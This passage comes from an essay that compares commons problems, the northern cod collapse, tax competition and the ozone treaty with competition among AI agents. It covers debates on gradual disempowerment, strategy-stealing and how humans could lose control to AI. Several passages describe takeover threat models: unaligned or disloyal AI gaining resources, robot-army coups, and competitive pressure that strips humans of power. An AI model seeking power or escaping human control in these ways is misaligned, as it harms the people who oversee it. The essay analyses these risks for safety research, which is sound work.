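*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) made the problem famous with a pasture open to everyone, where each herdsman tries to keep as many cattle as he can. A herdsman gets the whole value of an extra animal, while all the herdsmen share the cost of the overgrazing. (The idea is older. The Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd asked in 1832 why the cattle on English commons were "so puny and stunted", as Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* recounts.)

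Suppose nine herdsmen share a pasture, and each animal earns its owner 180 a year, minus 1 for every animal on the pasture. If each herdsman keeps 10 animals, there are 90 in all, every animal earns 90 and each herdsman gets 900. They can't all do better than that. But a herdsman who adds an eleventh animal gets 11 × 89 = 979. He gains 79, and the other eight lose 10 each. The others have the same incentive, so they all keep adding animals until each has 18. Every animal then earns only 18, and each herdsman gets 324.

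Loyal employees would not change this. A hired herder who faithfully serves one of the nine brings in the extra animals because his employer earns more with them, even though he can explain exactly what will result.

Unlike Hardin's herdsmen, real herdsmen often discuss their shared pasture, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many cases in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than they could feed through the winter. The villagers were still managing the pasture together more than 450 years later.

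In her 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom described experiments in which anonymous people who couldn't communicate took too much from a shared resource. Letting them talk reduced the damage, even though nothing forced them to keep their promises. Standard game theory predicts that such talk makes no difference.

Ostrom identified eight features that long-lasting arrangements for managing shared resources tended to have. Her cases were mostly villages, irrigation systems and inshore fisheries, so it is a matter of judgement how well each would apply to AI agents that act at machine speed for rival owners.

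| Ostrom's principle | Among fast AI agents with rival owners |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Hard. An owner can start a thousand new agents overnight, so limits would have to apply to owners or to computing power. |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match benefits to costs | Fairly easy. Agents can calculate shares precisely and update them often. |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | Doubtful. Owners could negotiate through their agents, but employees and the public would need a say too. |
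| Monitors who answer to the users | Possible. Software can record every action, but rivals would have to open their records to someone they all trust. |
| Mild penalties first, heavier ones for repeat offenders | Hard. A fast agent could do serious damage before the first warning. |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | Easy if machines settle them, slow if people do. |
| Governments let users make their own rules | Uncertain. Competition law may treat an agreement between rivals as a cartel. |
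| Small groups organised within larger ones | Partly in place. Companies already answer to national regulators, but international bodies are weak. |

The features that look hardest to reproduce depend on things happening slowly. A villager with one cow too many adds only a summer's extra grazing, so a small fine from the neighbours is enough. Monitoring may also be harder than it looks. Villagers can see how many cows are on the mountain, but in the check-in game a record could show only that a human clicked "approve" before every large decision, not whether anybody had thought about it.

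### The northern cod

Fishers off Newfoundland and Labrador caught about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year in the century before 1950, according to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a briefing for Canada's parliament. Then large trawlers arrived that could freeze their catch on board and stay at sea for months. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium* reports that foreign fleets, mostly from the Soviet Union, Spain, France and Portugal, took about 80% of the record catch in 1968. No country controlled most of these waters, so the fishery at this stage closely resembled Hardin's pasture.

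| Year | Quota (thousand tonnes) | Catch (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | none | 810 |
| 1974 | 657 | 372 |
| 1978 | 135 | 138 |
| 1988 | 266 | 269 |
| 1989 | 235 | 253 |
| 1991 | 190 | 150 |

The first quotas didn't limit catches because they were far above what the fleets could catch. In 1977 Canada claimed control of the sea out to 200 nautical miles. Only about 3–5% of the cod stock was usually outside that line, so one government could now decide how much cod people caught, which should have ended the dilemma. Hakai Magazine's *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?* describes a model which suggests that careful management from then on could have sustained catches of around 200,000 tonnes a year. Instead, Canada replaced the foreign trawlers with a heavily subsidised fleet of its own.

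In January 1989 government scientists advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000 to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". When a review panel asked for further cuts in 1990, the government said it could not go that far that year. By 1992 the weight of fish old enough to spawn had fallen to between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, from 1.6 million thirty years earlier.

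The minister had some reason to doubt his scientific advisers. For years they had judged the size of the cod stock partly by how easily trawlers filled their nets, and better equipment kept the nets full while the fish disappeared. A 1989 review found that they had overestimated the stock by as much as 100%. Inshore fishers had reported that cod were getting smaller and scarcer, but the scientists paid little attention to these reports.

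Canada closed the cod fishery on 2 July 1992. About 30,000 people in Newfoundland and Labrador lost their jobs, roughly 12% of the province's labour force, and its population fell by a tenth over the next ten years. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Economic Impacts of the Cod Moratorium* describes federal programmes that paid fishers and plant workers a few hundred dollars a week and tried, with little success, to retrain them. By 1995, snow crab and other shellfish had made the province's total catch worth more than before the closure, but most of the fish-plant jobs did not return.

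The cod took much longer to recover. The commercial fishery reopened in 2024, and in June 2026 the government raised the quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. In the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026), officials called the stock healthy for the first time since 1992. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) puts the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, about a third of Emery's figure for the early 1960s. It warns that scientists have repeatedly lowered the level they count as healthy, which makes the recovery look better than fish numbers alone would justify. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, wanted total catches to stay at the previous year's level until the stock had been growing for longer.

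Fishing was also not the only cause of the cod collapse. The sea was unusually cold around 1990, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. The share of cod dying from causes other than fishing rose sharply over the next few years.

The case is therefore mixed. Before 1977 it was a collective-action failure between countries. After 1977 Canada made most of the decisions, although European fleets still overfished the edge of the stock. The minister who set the 1989 quota was arguably serving fishing communities faithfully, since they wanted their jobs that year. But they also wanted a fishery in ten years, and Byrnes worries about the same conflict between wishes in AI assistants. The case is some evidence that removing a rival is not enough, and that an adviser who has been wrong for years may be ignored when finally right.

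The collapse of the Newfoundland cod fishery is poor evidence for a loss of human control. The fishing villages lost their livelihood and much of their influence, but the government could end a 500-year-old industry with one order and keep it mostly closed for 32 years. Neither the trawlers nor the battleships that navies scrapped after 1922 could resist the decision to stop using them.

### Giving fishers a share

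A total quota can protect the fish and still leave fishers racing each other to catch them before the quota runs out. Governments have tried to stop this race with catch shares, which give each fisher, community or cooperative a fixed percentage of the total. Most shares can be sold. A share becomes more valuable if the fish recover, so owners have a reason to want low quotas now.

Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, tested the idea on a database of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted tradable catch shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was less than a tenth of its earlier record. By 2003 about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed, but the rate among those with catch shares was about half the rate among the rest. When they compared fisheries in similar ecosystems or with similar species, the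 gap was about 7 percentage points. Each additional year with shares reduced the risk by about another half a percentage point, enough to cancel the worldwide trend towards collapse.

"Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?" estimated that only 9% of fisheries would have collapsed by 2003 if all of them had switched to catch shares in 1970. The estimate depends on shares working as well everywhere as they did in places like Iceland, New Zealand and Alaska.

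Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, pointed out that governments may introduce shares where a fishery is already doing well, since there is more money to divide. The healthy stock would then be a cause of the policy, not its result. They found that fisheries with and without shares had already been on different paths before the shares were introduced. To get around this, they used a country's quotas for other resources and pollution, such as those for forests, hunting and emissions, as a sign of how inclined its government is to use such policies. They still found that shares or similar rights lowered the probability of collapse by about 7–8% on average, but the effect took around ten years to appear and was stronger in countries that protect property well.

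Studies that measure the fish in the sea as well as the catch have been less encouraging. One compared 15 catch-share programmes in the United States and Canada with other fisheries. Lenfest Ocean Program's *New Study Finds Catch Shares Improve Consistency, Not Health, of Fisheries* reports that the programmes made fisheries steadier from year to year but did not leave more fish in the water. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Catch Shares, Stakeholder Values, and Management Objectives* concludes that an enforced limit on the whole fleet is what usually prevents overfishing.

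The American record supports this. A 1996 law requires regulators to cut the catch of any overfished stock until it recovers, normally within ten years. *Regulating Biological Resources* (Frank and Oremus, 2025) compared depleted American stocks with European ones that had no such rule at the time. The American stocks grew by 52% relative to the European ones, and fishers' revenue returned to at least its earlier level. By 2020 regulators had rebuilt 47 stocks. Results were worse where fishers often exceeded their limits, as in New England.

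Catch shares and catch limits both require an authority that everyone in the fishery has to obey. Coastal states became that authority once they controlled their own waters. Two AI companies in the same country also share an authority, but companies in rival countries do not unless their governments agree to act together.

### Corporate tax

Companies can move their profits to countries with low taxes, sometimes without moving anything else. This gives each government a reason to undercut the others. Britain lowered its main corporate tax rate from 52% to 35% between 1982 and 1986, and the United States cut its federal rate from 46% to 34% in its 1986 tax reform. Many countries followed. The OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026) reports an average rate of 28.0% in 2000 and 21.5% in 2019.

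The fall then stopped, and the average rate was 21.2% in both 2020 and 2026. Rates never came close to zero in most of the world. In 2025, 11 of the 145 jurisdictions in OECD figures had no corporate tax or a zero rate, while 26 charged 30% or more, including France at 36.1%. A large country with customers and skilled workers can evidently keep a high rate without losing all its companies, and Britain even raised its rate from 19% to 25% in 2023.

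Governments kept their corporate tax revenue even as they cut rates. Corporate tax provided an average of 12.3% of all tax revenue in 2000 and 17.3% in 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026). Companies' profits may have grown, or governments may have closed loopholes. Governments might have collected more without tax competition, but anyone who looked only at the falling rates would have predicted much worse.

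In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinationals with revenues above €750 million. Suppose a company reports €100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%. The company pays €5 million there and owes another €10 million to reach the minimum. The low-tax country can collect the €10 million itself. If it doesn't, the country where the company has its headquarters can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates may. The company pays 15% in any case, so the low rate no longer attracts it, and the low-tax country would lose revenue by refusing to collect.

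Some of the countries that gained most from the old competition now profit from the new rule. Ireland expects €5 billion from it next year, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026), and Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect windfalls too. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, asks whether countries will simply move on to competing with tax incentives and looser regulation. This worry is serious because Alexander's account of competition predicts that people who can no longer trade away one thing will look for another to trade away.

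The agreement also has a large exemption for multinationals with American parents. Early in 2025 the US Congress considered a "revenge tax" on countries whose taxes it thought unfair to American companies. Congress dropped the plan, and the G7 countries announced that they would exempt these multinationals from parts of the minimum tax. The details followed on 5 January 2026, as Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026) explains. A country can still charge the top-up on profits that American companies report there. But if it chooses not to, no other country may charge it, because the exemption covers both back-up rules, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026). The members will review the arrangement by 2029.

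The OECD has suggested that countries stopped cutting tax rates partly because they saw the minimum tax coming, as Regfollower (2024) reported. But average rates had almost stopped falling by 2020, a year before the deal, so something else probably helped.

Tax competition comes closest of all the cases here to every participant losing control at once. If a finance minister would like to tax companies at 40% but doesn't dare to, both the minister and the voters have lost some freedom to decide, even though the minister may have served those voters faithfully. But shareholders gained what the treasuries gave up, and governments kept enough power to agree on a minimum rate when they wanted one.

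### Environmental rules

The evidence that competition drives down environmental standards is much weaker than the evidence that it drives down taxes, even though factories save money where they can pollute freely. In 1995, the economist Adam Jaffe and colleagues reviewed the American research and found little sign that environmental rules had much harmed manufacturers' competitiveness. Later studies with better data found that strict rules do push some polluting production abroad. Companies therefore respond to the rules, but a race to the bottom also requires governments to relax them in response.

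The political scientist David Konisky looked for such a response in how American states enforced federal pollution laws. He reported in 2007 that states did react to the states they competed with, but not in the consistently downward pattern a race to the bottom would produce. Competition can even raise standards, which David Vogel called the "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. Carmakers that had to meet California's strict emission rules to sell there had less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere.

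The size of the saving probably explains much of the difference. For most factories, pollution control costs little compared with wages, materials and transport, and moving a factory is expensive. Moving profits may take only some paperwork and can save a fifth of them or more. The environmental record is the better guide to AI if human oversight costs companies about as little as pollution control does, and the tax record is the better guide if oversight costs as much as a 30% tax on profits. Tax rates fell by about a quarter in two decades and then levelled off.

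### Which cases people remember

Someone who wants to show that competition ruins things will naturally choose cases where it did. Duvenaud's examples of problems that people saw coming all ended in disaster. Such a list is unlikely to include successes like the protection of the ozone layer. That looked like a very hard problem in the 1980s, because every country could keep making cheap chemicals for refrigerators and spray cans while the whole world shared the damage.

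In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, and they later agreed to phase almost all of them out. Every country has since joined, production has fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040. Members may not trade in the chemicals with non-members, and rich members help pay poorer members' costs. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

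The ozone problem was easier to solve than it looked, though. Only a few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. The United States, the largest producer, never faced a true prisoner's dilemma, because it expected cuts in its own production to prevent enough skin cancers to be worthwhile whatever other countries did.

The evidence for optimism is also selective. Ostrom drew her principles largely from long-lasting institutions, so her evidence shows that people can govern a shared resource well, but not how often they do. She also described communities that failed, but nobody knows how many pastures and fisheries disappeared without leaving records.

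A useful base rate requires a list of cases chosen without regard to how they ended. The fisheries database comes closest, with a collapse rate of about 27% in 2003. But its definition of collapse depends on the catch, so a fishery that regulators have closed looks the same as one that has run out of fish. Canada's fishers landed about 28,000 tonnes of northern cod in 2025, which is 3.5% of the 1968 record. By that definition the stock is still collapsed, even though officials now call it healthy. Fisheries also differ greatly in how well governments manage them, so 27% is at best a rough guide to how often people badly damage a shared resource, and it can't be converted into a probability for AI.

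None of these cases ended with all humans permanently losing control. The Canadian government was still in charge of the fishery after the cod collapse, and national governments were still setting tax rates after forty years of tax competition. This is less comforting than it sounds, because fishing boats and tax codes could not have taken over from the people who used them, so these cases could hardly have ended any other way.

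## Whether competition wastes power or moves it out of human hands

Greenblatt expects rivalry between faithful AI systems to end like the naval race and the cod collapse, with much waste but no transfer of power to anything non-human. David Krueger, an AI researcher and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that such transfers already happen, because corruption and failed coordination hand power to bureaucracies and automated decision systems.

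### How much rivalry can burn

Economists often study this kind of waste with a contest named after Gordon Tullock. Rivals each spend as much as they like to win a prize, and nobody gets the money back. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Companies lobbying for the same government licence are in roughly this position.

Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 100. If one spends *x* and the other spends *y*, the first can expect to gain 100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. One more unit of spending raises its expected prize by about 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)², so it keeps spending until that increase falls to 1. For two equal rivals, this happens when each spends 25, so together they use up 50. Each then has an even chance of the prize, worth 50, and an expected net gain of 25. If one spent 30 while the other stayed at 25, its chance of winning would rise to about 55%,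 but its expected net gain would fall to about 24.5.

Suppose ten rivals with equal chances of winning each spend 9 to compete for a prize worth 100. Together they waste 90, and each can expect to gain only 1. If they had drawn lots instead, each could have expected to gain 10.

Competition can therefore waste most of what is at stake. But one of the ten rivals still wins the prize, and adding more rivals never gives it to somebody who didn't compete. Power leaves human hands only if a non-human competes or the rivals pay non-humans. If AI lobbyists could own property and kept their fees, they would collect 90 out of 100 whoever won. If they own nothing, the fees go to the people who own them.

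Greenblatt finds it quite plausible that conflict during a very fast AI transition would kill more than half of all people, but he still expects some of the survivors to be in control.

### Krueger's two groups

Krueger's evidence that competition moves power out of human hands was that people had to put up with "stupid automated decision-making systems" even before modern AI. A clerk who refuses a benefit because of a program's output has lost some discretion, but a minister can order a different program, and the old one won't resist. Krueger also said his main point was that so much dysfunction shows how badly the world already works.

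Krueger's model is more persuasive. Two teams of humans and AIs compete, and humans start out in charge of both. Each team decides whether its humans should stay in charge for the next week, and whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A's humans ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible, while team B's humans ask for the same thing on the condition that they are sure to stay in charge. Krueger predicts that team A will survive and that its humans will no longer be in power.

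Unlike the Tullock contest, this does move power out of human hands, even though no AI disobeys anyone. A's humans give up their control, and competition then removes the humans who kept theirs.

Greenblatt thought the model reasonable but asked why both teams couldn't survive. He suggested measuring how much power B loses relative to A and whether that loss continues. He gave the teams random head starts, so that a tiny handicap would not decide every race. He also changed B's instruction, so that B's humans ask their AI to make *them* as powerful as possible on average. This change matters because an AI that has to be sure its owners stay in charge must turn down gambles that A's AI can take.

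With these changes, he argued, B's AI can compete exactly as A's does. It lets its humans decide how to use the resources in the long run and spends a tiny fraction of them on keeping those humans alive. If the winner takes everything, B wins almost half the time.

Another participant doubted that the fraction would be tiny, since the land and energy that support one person could run a lot of AI. Greenblatt answered that feeding everyone takes about 1% of the world's output, and that this share would shrink as the economy grew. The participant replied that living as comfortably as people do now would take closer to 100% of today's output. That is true, but an economy that grew by 30% a year would be a hundred times larger after 18 years, and today's standard of living would then take 1% of its output.

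The same participant imagined a company that spends $5,000 a month on one human worker and another $5,000 on five AI workers. Its rival spends $10,000 on ten AI workers, so investors back the rival. This is a good reason to expect people to lose their jobs, which Greenblatt doesn't dispute, but it doesn't show power leaving human hands, because the rival's investors are also people.

The weak point of Krueger's model is its assumption that A's humans seek power for the team but forget to ask for any themselves. Some people might do this because they serve an institution or expect to take charge again after winning. If the winner takes everything and human control is a serious handicap, one such team among many is enough for humans to lose power. Greenblatt thought the underlying disagreement was about how long the handicap lasts, with Krueger expecting a permanent alignment tax and Greenblatt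 expecting a one-time tax.

### Costs that grow and costs that don't

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 30% a year. The first reinvests everything. The second spends 5% of its earnings on human ends, such as food, housing and time for people to review decisions, so it grows by 28.5% a year. The second group's wealth as a share of the first's falls by about 1.2% a year and halves about every 60 years.

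Now suppose the second group gives up 5 at the start and then reinvests everything too. It has 95 against 100, or 48.7% of the total, and its share stays constant.

| Years | Second group's share with a lasting cost | Second group's share with a one-time cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48.7% |
| 20 | 44% | 48.7% |
| 60 | 33% | 48.7% |
| 120 | 20% | 48.7% |
| 300 | 3% | 48.7% |

A cost that recurs every year can have the same effect as a one-time cost. In the first year, the group with the lasting cost sets aside 1.5. If it kept setting aside 1.5 every year, it would end up 5% behind its rival and fall no further, because 5 invested at 30% yields 1.5 a year forever. The group falls behind without limit only if the amount keeps growing along with its wealth.

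Feeding people is a fixed cost, since they don't eat more when the economy doubles. Checking large decisions takes more human work as the economy grows if the number of such decisions grows with it. Greenblatt's account therefore best fits owners who want to be fed, housed and obeyed, while Krueger's best fits owners who want to understand and approve what their AI is doing.

Even a lasting cost of this size has a slow effect. By the time the ratio halves, the first group is more than six million times as rich as when it started, which is hard to imagine on one planet. If growth hit physical limits after 20 years, with the first group 190 times its original size, the second would still have 44% of the total. But if the second group set aside half its earnings and grew by 15% a year, its share would be down to 8% by then. Nobody knows which of these two costs is closer to the real cost of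 keeping people in charge of AI.

The second group also becomes enormously richer in absolute terms, even as it loses influence. The model assumes that the richer group leaves the poorer one alone, which is a lot to assume once the richer group is ten times as strong.

### Saving now and spending later

Greenblatt's claim that B can copy A relies on an idea from Christiano. In some two-player games, including noughts and crosses, it can be proved that the second player has no strategy that is sure to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too, since an extra move never hurts in these games. Mathematicians call this argument strategy-stealing.

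In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano applies this idea to the long-run future. He supposes that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning resources and power that people can use later for whatever they turn out to want. A group that wants a humane future and a group that wants a world full of paperclips would then differ only in how they eventually used what they gained, just as the two steel companies make identical decisions until one of them pays its shareholders.

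He had argued in 2013 that competition favours patience more than it favours selfishness. An altruist who cares about the distant future has as much reason as an egoist to survive and gather resources. Evolution worked differently because animals don't plan far ahead and parents can't choose their children's values, but people who build AI systems may be able to plan ahead and choose their systems' values. This contradicts Alexander's account of competition, at least for values that can be satisfied later. Leisure this afternoon and a say in this year's decisions are not values of that kind.

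People who refuse to wait lose some influence over the future. In Christiano's example, unaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and puts all of it into influencing the future, while humans have 99% and put in only a tenth of theirs. The AI's share of that influence rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano considers this a one-time loss and notes that the majority could recover some of it by taxing savers. But the loss is one-time only if people later save at the same rate as the AI. If they always saved less, they would be like the group that grows by 28.5%.

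The researcher Wei Dai found this too glib, because even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the future's potential value to them. He also saw a conflict between obeying people and competing on their behalf. Users make mistakes and can't follow very subtle strategies, so an AI that defers to their short-term wishes will do worse than one that simply pursues a long-term goal.

Christiano replied that he had a broad wish in mind, something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano said those passages described systems used in one step of training. The AI that people finally deploy, he said, would act on what its user would want after reflection, because users often can't tell whether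 they are in control.

That answer makes the AI competitive, but it also makes its owner more dependent on trust. An owner who can't tell whether they are in control also can't tell whether a brilliant plan comes from a loyal AI or a disloyal one. Christiano was particularly worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. That mistake would move power out of human hands without wasting any, but only because the AI that received it was not faithful.

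### Rivals who like the race

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in a July 2025 talk whether goodness can compete. He thinks Alexander's essay treats two problems as one. The first is waste, as in an arms race, where everyone would prefer smaller arsenals and so has a reason to seek an agreement. He is optimistic that better technology will help people avoid many losses of this kind. The second, harder problem arises when some values have a competitive advantage even if nothing is wasted, because strategy-stealing has failed.

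His extreme example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Even an AI that wanted to make paperclips would find this crazy, since it needs the galaxy for paperclips, and it would gladly sign a treaty against burning galaxies this way. The locust has no reason to sign, because it only wants to expand as fast as possible.

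Carlsmith also lists more ordinary handicaps. Good agents may refuse to lie or to use strategies that cause suffering, and they may have frail human bodies to protect. They may also insist that their successors share their values, while a less selective rival builds whatever successor is strongest. Solving technical alignment would not remove any of these handicaps, because they come from what people value, not from the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue it.

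If every AI is faithful to somebody, though, the locust has to come from what somebody asks for. A few people may value growth for its own sake. Others may build a locust by accident when they tell an AI to make their company as powerful as possible, as Krueger's team A does. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he thinks evolutionary pressure produces beings that like growth for its own sake by default. That may be right over a very long time, but the fastest growers can spread only if agents vary and policing is weak enough.

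There would be plenty of time to police locusts if their growth advantage were small. Locusts that started with 1% of the world's wealth and grew by 30% a year, while everyone else grew by 28.5%, would need about 400 years to catch up. With an advantage of 15 percentage points, they would need fewer than 40 years.

Carlsmith's remedy is to stop people from creating such agents or to keep the agents weak. He finds this frightening as well, because an authority strong enough to do it could become totalitarian or stop civilisation from changing. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such restriction.

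### Would competition produce decent values anyway?

Losing control to AI systems would be less disastrous if the systems were kind. In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition doesn't have to destroy everything people value, because it produced those values. Affection and friendship help animals cooperate, anger helps them punish cheats, and curiosity helps them learn. Whole societies use honour and justice to encourage cooperation.

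Fierce competition doesn't make everything alike, either. Plankton compete intensely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it. Carlsmith similarly said that a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land.

Millidge thinks cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can stop a bully. They need to gain from trading with each other, to meet repeatedly and to remember who cheated. Their computing power must also be limited, so that they rely on rules like "don't steal" instead of working out every case separately.

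AI could undermine several of these conditions. One system might become stronger than all the others combined. Systems that single-mindedly pursue one goal would have less to trade than people, who want many things at different times. Very capable systems might calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them and have no use for moral rules. They might also understand each other's thinking so well that cheating became impossible, or merge so fully that it no longer made sense to describe them as separate systems cooperating.

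One commenter objected that the machines' trust and affection might not extend to humans, and argued that a world of only companies would be dead, even though companies have reputations and keep agreements. Another commenter expected flexible, selfish and fast-copying agents to exploit people long before any cooperative order emerged. A third thought evolution could have solved the same problems with instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

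The first objection seems the strongest, because Millidge's conditions include roughly equal power. People who can neither contribute much to a coalition nor threaten to leave it have little to offer the machines, and would have to hope for charity. Millidge says he has no good answers, but he suggests making as many AI systems as possible share at least some human values, and connecting human brains directly to the AI economy so that people can take part in it.

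### Aristocrats and kings

The English aristocracy is probably the nearest historical test of whether owners can keep up with an economy that others run. Historians mostly give a different account from Duvenaud, who believed that the aristocrats had ended up slightly poorer. According to the textbook account in Macmillan's *The British Aristocracy*, the Industrial Revolution did individual landowners little financial harm. By the middle of the nineteenth century, more than half of Britain's farmland still belonged to a few thousand families, and the growing towns needed the food it produced. Landowners also dominated Parliament for most of the century. The historian David Cannadine dates their decline from about 1880. *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*, a review of his book in the London Review of Books, puts the peak of their wealth and power in 1870, about a hundred years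 after the Industrial Revolution began.

Many of them also took part in the new economy. *The English Landed Estate in the Age of Coal and Iron* (online 2011) describes a class that was "increasingly amphibious", at home in both the city and the countryside. The Dukes of Westminster and Bedford and the Marquess of Bute became very rich from urban land and industry.

In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton checked the story against the wealth that hereditary peers left when they died. They found that the decline began only after the First World War and was not linked to farmland prices. On average, peers stayed about as rich as other people at the top of the wealth distribution. Their share of the country's wealth shrank over the twentieth century, but so did the share of the rich in general. Peers avoided inheritance tax, so they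 may have been richer than the records show. Successful businessmen also received titles, which may have kept the average up while some old families grew poorer.

Duvenaud therefore seems to be wrong about the aristocrats' money, or at least more than a century too early. The evidence favours Greenblatt, since owners who did little of the new work still profited from it for generations. Duvenaud is right that the aristocrats lost political power. In 1911 the House of Lords gave up its veto over most laws after the government threatened to create enough new peers to outvote it. That power went to the elected House of Commons.

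Kings are a better example of ownership without control. Duvenaud exaggerates when he says they once had absolute power, since English kings had needed Parliament's consent for most taxes for centuries, but they owned a great deal of land. In 1760 George III handed the income from most of it to Parliament in return for a fixed annual payment. The land earned little at the time and the payment was generous, so a faithful adviser might well have recommended the deal. The land is now worth billions, and the monarch still legally owns it but can't sell it or decide how to manage it.

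Owners of AI companies could make the same mistake by trading their shares for a comfortable fixed income just before the economy grew a hundredfold. They would be no poorer than before but would have almost no influence. But the king's land went to a Parliament of other people, and the shares would go to whoever bought them.

### When nobody needs people's work

Power passed from kings and aristocrats to other humans partly because only humans could use it. Merchants had money to lend, and factory workers and soldiers could refuse to work or fight. If AI can run companies, collect taxes and command armies, people who lose those roles could be replaced by AI rather than by other people.

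But AI can do the work while humans keep the power. Carlsmith compares AI labour to that of a security guard whom parents hire to protect their children. The guard works according to the parents' wishes, and the children benefit. Similarly, if an AI that obeys the finance minister runs the tax office, the minister gains power, because no officials are left who might refuse an order.

Replacing human labour with faithful AI would therefore first concentrate power among the people who give the orders. Duvenaud gives the example of a coup. If someone goes on the radio today and claims to be the new president, officials can phone soldiers they know and ask what is going on. With an army of robots, a few people with administrator access could take over without persuading anybody.

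He also argues that governments have always needed most of their people alive. Even North Korea has to feed its farmers and soldiers, and the most murderous regimes have killed only a fraction of their populations. Being needed was never strong protection. In the 1970s the Khmer Rouge, his example of the worst case, caused the deaths of around a fifth of Cambodia's population in under four years. But it gave the survivors something to bargain with. People whose work nobody needed would find it much harder to take power back from a small ruling group than Parliament did from the kings.

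Something else has to happen for even the ruling group to lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a plausible but not convincing version in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. Duvenaud suggests a slower route, starting with a long boom in which people live in luxury while the machine economy grows, until land or energy becomes scarce. By then a family on an acre of land may look "criminally decadent", because the same sunlight and energy could run millions of virtual beings. Governments already tax property in ways that push older people out of houses too large for them.

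Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, thought people would have secured a permanent share of the Earth by then, since the Earth is tiny compared with the resources in the rest of the solar system. Duvenaud answered that this requires an authority that can make promises on everybody's behalf. His scenario also requires somebody to want the acre. Faithful AI systems would not want it for themselves, so the pressure would have to come from other people or from AI systems that had gained political rights.

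If that pressure led to a tax on the value of land, the family would be in the position of Duvenaud's monkeys, who go broke paying rent on their forest. In a growing economy, the fixed cost of feeding a family would soon become trivial. But the tax would rise with the value of what the machines could do with the land, so the cost of staying on the acre would grow as fast as the economy.

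## Whether more capable agents find it easier to cooperate

The family could keep its acre if every powerful group agreed to leave it alone and kept its word. Duvenaud isn't sure that AI would make such agreements easier. In his 2025 exchange with Greenblatt, he said the empirical crux for him was whether collective-action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

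He imagined several local powers in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. But they might also rush to bind themselves to demands before the others could, or use more exotic strategies that still prevent a settlement. Less sophisticated diplomats might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would eventually leave their side powerless. (This last problem comes from some diplomats being cleverer than others, so it could disappear if everyone really did get smarter together.)

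### Why rational states fight

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two states with $100 to divide. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

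Fearon sets aside two common explanations of war: that leaders are irrational, and that they enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the burdens. A capable AI diplomat that was faithful to the citizens would remove both causes, at least if people followed its advice. Fearon then considers three things that could still prevent a settlement.

**Private information** can prevent states from reaching a settlement. If each state is sure it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to bluff. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave this little weight because Russia had a reason to say it whether or not it was true. States may also keep information secret to protect their military plans.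 Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about an even chance of winning, while Russian leaders were almost certain of victory. Japan could have corrected them only by explaining how it planned to win, which would have helped Russia stop it.

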